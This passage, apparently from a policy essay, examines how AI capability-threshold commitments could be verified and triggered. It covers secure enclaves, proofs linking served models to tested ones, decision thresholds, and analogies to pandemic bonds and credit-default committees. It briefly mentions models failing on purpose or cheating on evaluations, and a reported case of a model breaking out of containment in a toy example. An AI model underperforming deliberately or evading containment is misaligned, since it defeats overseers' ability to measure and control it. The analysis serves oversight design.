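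The loss of transcripts is harder to accept, because evaluators need to read what a model wrote to notice refusals, cheating or signs that it failed on purpose. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave releases only a single overall result. The program inside the enclave could count refusals, or retrain the model on a worked example and report the new score as well. But experts were often wrong in AISI's auditing game, so an automatic check alone would not be reassuring. It would be better to send the transcripts to the evaluator but not to the public, if the developer agreed.

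### Linking the tested model to the one in use

South and colleagues describe a "Volkswagen scenario", in which a company reports safety results for one model and serves customers another. Someone trying to avoid a safety trigger could similarly test a weak model and release a strong one. The signed score in the example would be genuine, but it would apply only to the weak model.

The most direct remedy is to serve the model from an enclave too. In the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave loads the model and runs it only if its fingerprint matches the one in the public record of the test. Each reply carries a signature that ties it to the tested weights and their score. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, did not yet offer customers enclave-protected replies through their programming interfaces.

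Random challenges could provide a similar link without special hardware. The company answers customers at normal speed, records each reply, and must later prove that the committed model could have produced the replies an auditor selects. If 1 percent of replies came from a different model, 300 random challenges would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 10 percent did, 29 challenges would be enough. South and colleagues concede that such a proof shows only that the company has a model that gives this reply, not that it used that model at the time. In practice, a different model would rarely produce exactly the same long reply.

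Song proposes checking random parts of the computation behind each reply, with the company's usual arithmetic instead of a whole-number version. The company would also commit to its hidden instructions, which can change what a model does even when the weights stay the same. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong and the auditor checks k random parts, the chance of finding an error is

1 − (1 − σ)^k

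A company may try many times to find a proof that happens to pass, so Song sets the number of samples, k, high enough to allow for an enormous number of attempts. With the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the words in every reply and might still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation. The default would catch a company that sent whole conversations to an untested model, but not one that mixed two models within each reply.

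None of these methods covers a model that a developer uses only inside the company, because outsiders receive no replies that they could challenge. A matching fingerprint also doesn't limit what customers add to the model. In the invented contract, users raised the score from 48 to 71 by adding search and repeated attempts, without changing the weights. Even a slight update produces a new fingerprint, so the contract would have to either require a new test for every update or define which changes are too small to matter.

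### Why use hardware that can fail

Anyone relying on an enclave has to trust its manufacturer, whose keys make the signatures credible. Researchers have found ways to interfere with enclaves' memory and to extract secrets by observing side effects of computation, such as timing. These attacks are easier for someone with physical access to the machine. Manufacturers can fix many flaws and stop accepting signatures from vulnerable versions, but discovering a flaw casts doubt on results signed earlier. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) concludes that the technology changes what people have to trust but doesn't remove the need for trust.

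Running the test on enclaves from several manufacturers makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose there are three enclaves, each with an independent 5 percent chance that an attacker can break it. If the contract requires all three to agree, the chance that an attacker can forge the result falls to about 1 in 8,000. But breaking any one enclave would expose the weights and the test questions, and the chance of that rises to about 14 percent.

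Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a chip manufacturer, but whoever produces the proof needs both the weights and the questions. A developer that won't hand over its weights would have to see the secret test. It couldn't change the model it had already committed to, but it could train the next one on those questions, so the evaluator would need a new test every time. Multi-party computation lets two sides calculate a joint result while each keeps its data secret, but it requires a lot of communication. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training one small image model this way could incur up to $450,000 in network fees if participants might cheat.

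Enclaves are the only one of these tools that could now plausibly protect both sides' secrets during a long test of a large model. A developer might let an outside evaluator test its full weights if nobody could copy them, and an evaluator could reuse questions that no developer had seen. Falsifying the result would require breaking the hardware or its software, which is much harder than leaving a number out of a report. It may still be worth trying when a low score is worth $600 million, as in the earlier example of a delayed release, so neither the developer nor anyone else who gains from the release should control the building where the enclave is kept.

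## Writing triggers that tolerate unreliable measurement

An enclave can certify that a model scored 48 on an agreed test, even if the same model could have scored 71 with better tools. Good evaluators can reduce such errors but not eliminate them. Whoever writes a commitment therefore has to decide how it should work when the report may be wrong.

### How sure is sure enough?

Take a commitment with a single decision, whether to apply a costly safeguard. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If it hasn't, applying the safeguard wastes an amount F, the cost of a false alarm. If it has, leaving the safeguard off loses an amount M, the cost of a miss. The expected loss is (1 − p) × F from acting and p × M from waiting, so acting is better when

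p > F / (F + M)

If missing a threshold crossing would do as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act once a crossing is more likely than not. If a miss would be nine times as harmful, the developer should act once the chance of a crossing exceeds 10 percent.

Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the pace of research, and an evaluator estimates an acceleration of 1.9, close to one estimate for Anthropic, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, as is common for ratios, so we can reasonably treat the logarithm of the acceleration as normally distributed. The logarithm then has a standard deviation of about 0.16, which puts the threshold about a third of a standard deviation above the estimate and gives a 37 percent chance that the true acceleration is over 2. Acting is right if a miss does more than 0.63 / 0.37, or about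 1.7, times as much harm as a false alarm. A developer that does nothing because 1.9 is below 2 is treating the two mistakes as equally harmful.

The 37 percent depends heavily on where the curve is centred. Even on a logarithmic scale, 1.9 is not quite in the middle of the interval, and an analyst who centred the curve on the midpoint, 2.05, would get 56 percent.

F and M are harder to estimate than p. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that a safeguard should reduce expected damage by more than its cost, including the benefits people lose through delay. He looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage. Suppose a model over the threshold has a 5 percent chance of contributing to a $100 billion catastrophe, and a safeguard would halve that chance at a cost of $0.6 billion. The safeguard averts $2.5 billion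 of expected damage, so F is $0.6 billion and M is $1.9 billion, the damage averted minus the safeguard's cost. The developer should act once p exceeds 24 percent.

That calculation includes everyone's losses, but the developer pays most of the $600 million, while other people would suffer most of the damage from a catastrophe. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, the safeguard would save it $250 million and cost it $600 million, so it would not act however high p was. The formula is therefore more useful to a regulator than to a company deciding for itself.

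It also treats a model at 1.99 as harmless and one at 2.01 as dangerous, when the danger probably rises gradually. It allows only two choices, but there is often a less disruptive one, such as restricting a model for two weeks while evaluators run more tests, and this can be worth doing at a much lower probability than a long delay. Finally, somebody has to report p, and a developer that knows the duty begins at 24 percent has a reason to report 20 percent.

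### Acting before the threshold

An early-warning margin puts the trigger below the threshold, and the formula shows how far below. If the duty should begin at a 24 percent chance of crossing, and measurements are as uncertain as in the example, the trigger should be set at an estimate of about 1.8. If the measurements were twice as uncertain, it should be set at about 1.6. A developer with imprecise tests would therefore face the duty sooner. This gives developers a reason to measure well, but also a reason to understate their uncertainty, so an outsider should set the interval.

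The margin also has to cover growth between tests. METR most recently estimated that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about fourfold every six months. If a developer tests twice a year and must have safeguards ready when a model's horizon reaches 24 hours, the trigger should be at about 6 hours, before any allowance for measurement error. The drawback is that some safeguards will be ready months before anyone needs them.

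Margins suit quantities that grow steadily, but they are less useful when evaluators treat a milder ability as a sign that a dangerous one is coming. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the milder ability may not be a prerequisite for the dangerous one, so a model could become dangerous without showing the sign. They add that evaluators can earn trust in their forecasts only by building a track record, and there may be too few generations of models to do that before dangerous abilities appear.

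A company can also use up a margin by moving the threshold. A short forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, suggests that developers should behave as if they had written their commitments several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause when AI showed what looked like deception or broke out of containment in a toy example, and the post argues that models have now done, or nearly done, such things. Imagining those earlier commitments is a useful test of whether a company has got used to warning signs that would once have alarmed it. It would not work as a binding rule, because people would disagree about what they would have written. Some thresholds also should change, because researchers have since learned which signs matter.

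### Requiring the developer to show safety

Reversing the burden of proof means that safeguards apply unless the developer shows that the model is below the threshold. This matters most when evidence is thin. Suppose nobody has run a proper test and experts would guess there is a 30 percent chance that the model has crossed the threshold. A rule that requires a positive finding would not trigger the safeguards, but a reversed rule would apply them until a test showed that the model was below the threshold. The developer is best placed to settle the question because it controls the model and most of the evidence.

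The drawback is that a developer may have to maintain safeguards for a long time because of doubt that nobody can resolve, as Anthropic did after releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter ones. If the safeguard were a pause, the developer would push hard for a favorable interpretation of its evidence.

Karnofsky proposes using a "limit eval" to decide when the burden should shift. Each threshold would have its own limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anybody could run within about a year. For a weapons threshold, a model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Developers could use cheaper tests if a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval may still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could show this, so he thinks the developer should assume a strong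 possibility that the model has it and act. The developer could then no longer justify delay by asking for a more realistic test. But somebody would still have to pay for the limit eval, and a developer could put off running it.

Test results can also be given an expiry date. If there is a 5 percent chance each month after release that users discover a technique that lifts the model over the threshold, then even a result that was right at first has a 23 percent chance of no longer holding after five months and 26 percent after six. If the duty to apply safeguards begins when that chance reaches 24 percent, the result should lapse during the sixth month, and the safeguards should apply until the developer has the model retested. Expiry deals with improvements in elicitation that no evaluator could have foreseen. However, retesting old models takes up the time of scarce evaluators, fixed deadlines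 encourage rushed work, and expiry does nothing about copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried a precise trigger for another kind of catastrophe, disease outbreaks. After Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, the bank wanted to get money to poor countries early in the next outbreak, so in 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money to the affected countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. In *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*, Alloway (2020) describes these conditions as an attempt to automate a decision that is usually political. A modelling firm, AIR Worldwide, checked the conditions against figures from the World Health Organization (WHO).

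The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the trigger conditions for a coronavirus. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. There had to be at least 250 cases and 250 deaths, including at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. Laboratories had to have confirmed more than a fifth of the cases, and cases in countries that borrow from the bank had to be growing exponentially.

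The rule for Ebola also required 20 deaths in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people there but only a few in neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) note in *The devil’s in the detail* that countries may have undercounted the deaths, which is a particular problem for a rule that depends on official counts. A smaller fund, which a committee of donors could spend at its discretion, paid $61.4 million towards fighting Ebola in Congo.

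For COVID-19, the 12 weeks ended in late March 2020. On 14 April, Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond* reported that the outbreak had failed the growth test and the bonds had not paid. Two days later, an AIR report using data up to 13 April found that the outbreak had passed the test in the week beginning 31 March. The bank's committee allocated $195.84 million, including money from related insurance contracts, on 27 April. That was 118 days after the official start of the outbreak and almost seven weeks after the WHO had called it a pandemic. The Center for Global Development cites WHO estimates that the cost of fighting Ebola in 2014 rose about a hundredfold in roughly the time one of these payouts would have taken.

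The contract executed as written, and nobody corrupted its oracle. Critics disagree about why its designers chose these triggers. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complex to make a payout less likely. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, agrees that the growth condition probably lowered the premiums by making payouts rarer, but doubts that investors demanded it, since it made the bonds harder for them to understand. He suggests the designers may have chosen a long window because early case counts are so erratic. His explanation is more worrying for AI, because it means careful, well-intentioned people can write a trigger that comes too late.

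Meenan also thinks the bonds might easily not have paid at all if reported cases had followed a slightly different path. By his count, seven conditions had to hold at once. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of being confirmed in time during a real pandemic, all seven would be confirmed in time in only 48 percent of pandemics. He recommends starting with simple triggers. When the bonds finally paid, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, but these came from 59 countries, so a count of affected countries would have given a much earlier warning.

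Using several simple triggers, any one of which is enough, catches more real crossings but raises more false alarms. If three triggers err independently, and each catches 70 percent of real crossings and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, together they catch 97 percent of crossings and give a false alarm 14 percent of the time. That is a good trade when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration is more like the bonds, since it isn't triggered if any one of its conditions is unmet.

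### Why more evaluators help less than expected

Adding evaluators reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If n evaluators are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.6, three evaluators are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.7.

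A correlation of 0.6 is realistic in at least one setting. Kota found correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 in the errors of the three AI models that settled Kalshi's questions. Human evaluators' errors may be more or less correlated, but evaluators often use similar methods and talk to one another. Hiring a third team to repeat the same cyber range exercise would probably add less than paying one team to run a trial with human participants.

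Disagreement among evaluators can be more useful than their average. Kota's models were right 97.87 percent of the time on the 47 percent of questions where they all agreed with high confidence. He suggests sending the rest to people. A safety rule could likewise accept a unanimous finding and require a deeper review whenever evaluators differ. It would still miss any error that all the evaluators shared.

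A rule that combines several scores may do better to use the highest one that passes review than the median, which price oracles use. An exchange's price can be wrong in either direction, but an evaluator who fails to bring out an ability always reports too low a score. If one team gets 71 and two others get 48, the 71 is probably the best guide to what the model can do, provided that reviewers find no leaked answers or grading mistakes. Using the highest score also means that a developer gains nothing by corrupting two evaluators out of three. But a single careless team can set off a false alarm, so the review has to be quick.

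### Paying for honest reports without an answer key

A developer could post a bond on its claim that a model is below the threshold, as users of the UMA oracle do for their answers, and leave the claim open to challenge for 30 days before release. Most claims would pass with little effort, and anyone with contrary evidence would have a reason to produce it.

If a challenger risks as much as it can win, a challenge is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50 percent sure of being right. If a commitment should trigger at 24 percent, it has to attract challengers who are much less sure, so the reward would have to be a little over three times what they risk. Challengers would also need to test the model before its release, which only employees and a few evaluators can do at present. Each challenge would have to end in a verdict, even though there is no known right answer to check it against.

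Economists have devised payment schemes, called peer prediction, that don't need an oracle. Each evaluator's pay depends on how its report compares with another evaluator's. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test gives an alarming result for 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Two evaluators test a model separately. If one gets an alarming result, there is a 43 percent chance that the other did too, compared with 12 percent if the first result is reassuring.

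Paying the evaluators just for agreeing, as in SchellingCoin, would fail here. An evaluator with an alarming result would know that the other evaluator was more likely to have a reassuring one, so it would earn more by hiding its own. Peer prediction corrects this by paying more for agreement on the rarer answer. If two alarming reports pay $3,000, two reassuring reports pay $1,000 and disagreement pays nothing, each evaluator can expect the following payments, provided the other is honest.

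| Result of the evaluator's own test | Expected pay for an alarming report | Expected pay for a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | $1,290 | $570 |
| Reassuring | $350 | $880 |

Honesty pays better in both cases, and nobody ever has to find out whether the model was dangerous.

The scheme fails if the evaluators can collude. Honest evaluators each earn about $950 on average, but they would each earn $1,000 by agreeing to call every model safe, or $3,000 by agreeing to call every model dangerous. More elaborate versions deduct an amount based on how often one evaluator's report on one model matches the other's report on a different model, so that giving the same answer every time earns nothing. These versions need a long series of models to work, and colluders can still base their answers on something irrelevant, such as the developer's name. Only a handful of organisations test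 frontier models, they know one another, and a developer with $600 million at stake could easily outbid these payments. Even without collusion, the scheme rewards evaluators for whatever their methods have in common, so two teams using the same flawed test would be paid for making the same error.

Peer prediction might still help with large numbers of smaller judgements, such as whether each of several thousand transcripts shows a model cheating. Reviewers could work anonymously on random samples, which would make collusion much harder.

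### Committees that rule on defaults

Credit default swaps are a working example of a financial contract whose trigger depends on human judgement. The buyer pays regular premiums, and the seller pays compensation if a named company defaults on its debts. It can be hard to say whether a company has defaulted, because it may persuade its creditors to accept less without missing a payment. Buyers and sellers once had to settle this between themselves, which often led to disputes. Since the 2008 financial crisis, committees of banks and investment firms have ruled on it for the whole market. The IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025) puts the market's size at $9 trillion.

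Committee members often hold swaps on the companies they rule on. To limit the harm from this conflict of interest, members must send lawyers instead of traders, a ruling needs a majority of 80 percent, and an undecided question goes to outside lawyers. The committees were designed for 15 voting firms, but membership has declined. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists 11 for most regions, eight of them dealers. When there are so few dealers, the rules of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees remove one of the other three firms at random from each case, leaving ten voters, of whom eight must agree.

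The safeguards were seriously tested in 2025. Ardagh, a packaging company, agreed with most of its creditors in July to exchange its debts for new notes and shares, and completed the exchange on 12 November. The committee accepted that this counted as a default by that day but split over whether the default had happened earlier. The date mattered because some swaps last only a few months, and Swissinfo reported that some buyers had closed their trades early. The committee referred the question to a panel of barristers, for only the second time over a European default, according to The Irish Times' *Hedge funds battle over CDS of Coulson’s junk-rated Ardagh* (2026).

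The ISDA External Review Panel's *Decision* (2025) unanimously ruled that the restructuring deal bound creditors once enough of them had agreed, and that this had happened by 7 October. One side had argued that the deal could not count while important conditions remained unmet, though formalities could be ignored. The panel rejected this test because the committee had not known which conditions remained. Such facts are rarely public, and nobody had a standard for telling a formality from an important condition. The panel accepted that under its reading a swap could pay out over a restructuring that never took place. It preferred a trigger that might give false alarms to one that depended on facts the committee couldn't see. It declined to say whether early triggers are better for the market in general, because it lacked data.

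The panel first met on 24 November and ruled on 15 December, which is quick for a legal dispute but was ten weeks after the date in question. Jones Day, which argued the winning side, reports in *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) that the ruling affected about 1,100 contracts worth more than $3.5 billion, and that the panel sided with a minority of the committee. Without the 80 percent rule, a majority of firms with a stake in the outcome could have imposed the answer that the panel found to be wrong.

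The market has since separated the people who write the rules from those who apply them. A new governance committee can change the rules after at least 30 days of public consultation but may not take part in any ruling (O'Malia, 2025, *Strengthening DC Governance*). A firm can sit on both this committee and the one that makes rulings, but it must have a different main representative on each. Anthropic had no such separation when it revised its acceleration threshold in July 2026 and then decided in August whether it had crossed that threshold.

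Still, IFR reports that regulators would like a fully independent committee, and AI companies have more need of one than banks do. Every swap has a buyer and a seller, so a ruling that cheats one side will meet a well-funded opponent. Many banks also trade in both directions and can't be sure which ruling will suit them next year. An AI developer always benefits from the same ruling, and the people who would be harmed by a missed trigger have no say in it.

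### Automatic rules or human judgement

Automatic rules resist pressure, but they are carried out even when they give the wrong result. During the Ebola outbreak, no official could be persuaded to withhold the bonds' money, or to release it when it was obviously needed. People using their judgement can correct such errors, but they may yield to pressure, which Karnofsky felt while assessing Anthropic's models.

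How well judgement works depends on what the people exercising it stand to lose. The donors' committee released money for Ebola readily, and its members lost nothing by doing so. After the bonds failed, lawyers at Brown Rudnick suggested replacing the automatic conditions with a vote by altruistic investors, according to Alloway, but those investors would have been voting to give up their own money. A developer deciding whether its own model is too dangerous to release is in much the same position.

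In April the swap market's Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) consulted on proposals to accept some questions automatically, mainly about widely traded companies, and to let the ruling committees give fuller reasons for their decisions. Its *GC Meeting February 2026 Minutes* (2026) also record support for letting those committees amend rules during a live case, limited to what that case requires. People with long experience of such triggers thus seem to want automatic handling of routine steps and some freedom in unusual cases. Because a developer could call any case unusual, that freedom is the riskier feature to copy in AI safety commitments.

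Economists explain the limits of such rules by distinguishing what the parties to a contract can observe from what a court can verify. A firm and its supplier may both know that the supplier's work is poor, yet the firm may be unable to prove it to a judge. A contract that depends on the quality of the work is then hard to enforce, so the parties either tie payment to something provable, such as a delivery date, or leave the matter open and agree on who will decide. Microsoft and OpenAI first agreed on who would decide whether AGI had been reached, and later tied the payments to a date.

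Dangerous capability is often hard even to observe. METR and Anthropic saw the same internal evidence about the pace of research and were unsure how to interpret it, and a judge would have had less evidence than they did. Attestation can make a score verifiable, but not the danger it represents. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, which rule on swaps, face a milder version of this problem. They may not discuss whether a default has occurred until they have public information about it, which lets others check their rulings but leaves them unaware of facts the company knows. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee has been debating whether to let them see confidential debt documents under nondisclosure agreements.

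If a contract can't define the danger in terms a court could check, it can still specify who decides and what happens in the meantime. The invented contract with the cloud company could have used three ranges instead of a single mark at 60. A score below 45 would open access, and a score of 60 or more would block it. A score in between would keep access closed while an outside panel with the full test records decided. The panel could also lift a block, but only if it published its reasons. If it failed to decide, access would stay closed.

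The panel would have reviewed the first model's score of 48 and could have seen that evaluators ran the test without search and allowed only one attempt per question. The second model's 64 would still have blocked access, but the developer could have shown the panel the forty leaked answers and had the block lifted within weeks instead of months. Both errors become correctable because the decision no longer depends on the score alone. The panel would need members whom the developer neither chose nor paid. A developer determined to avoid the panel would now aim for a score of 44.
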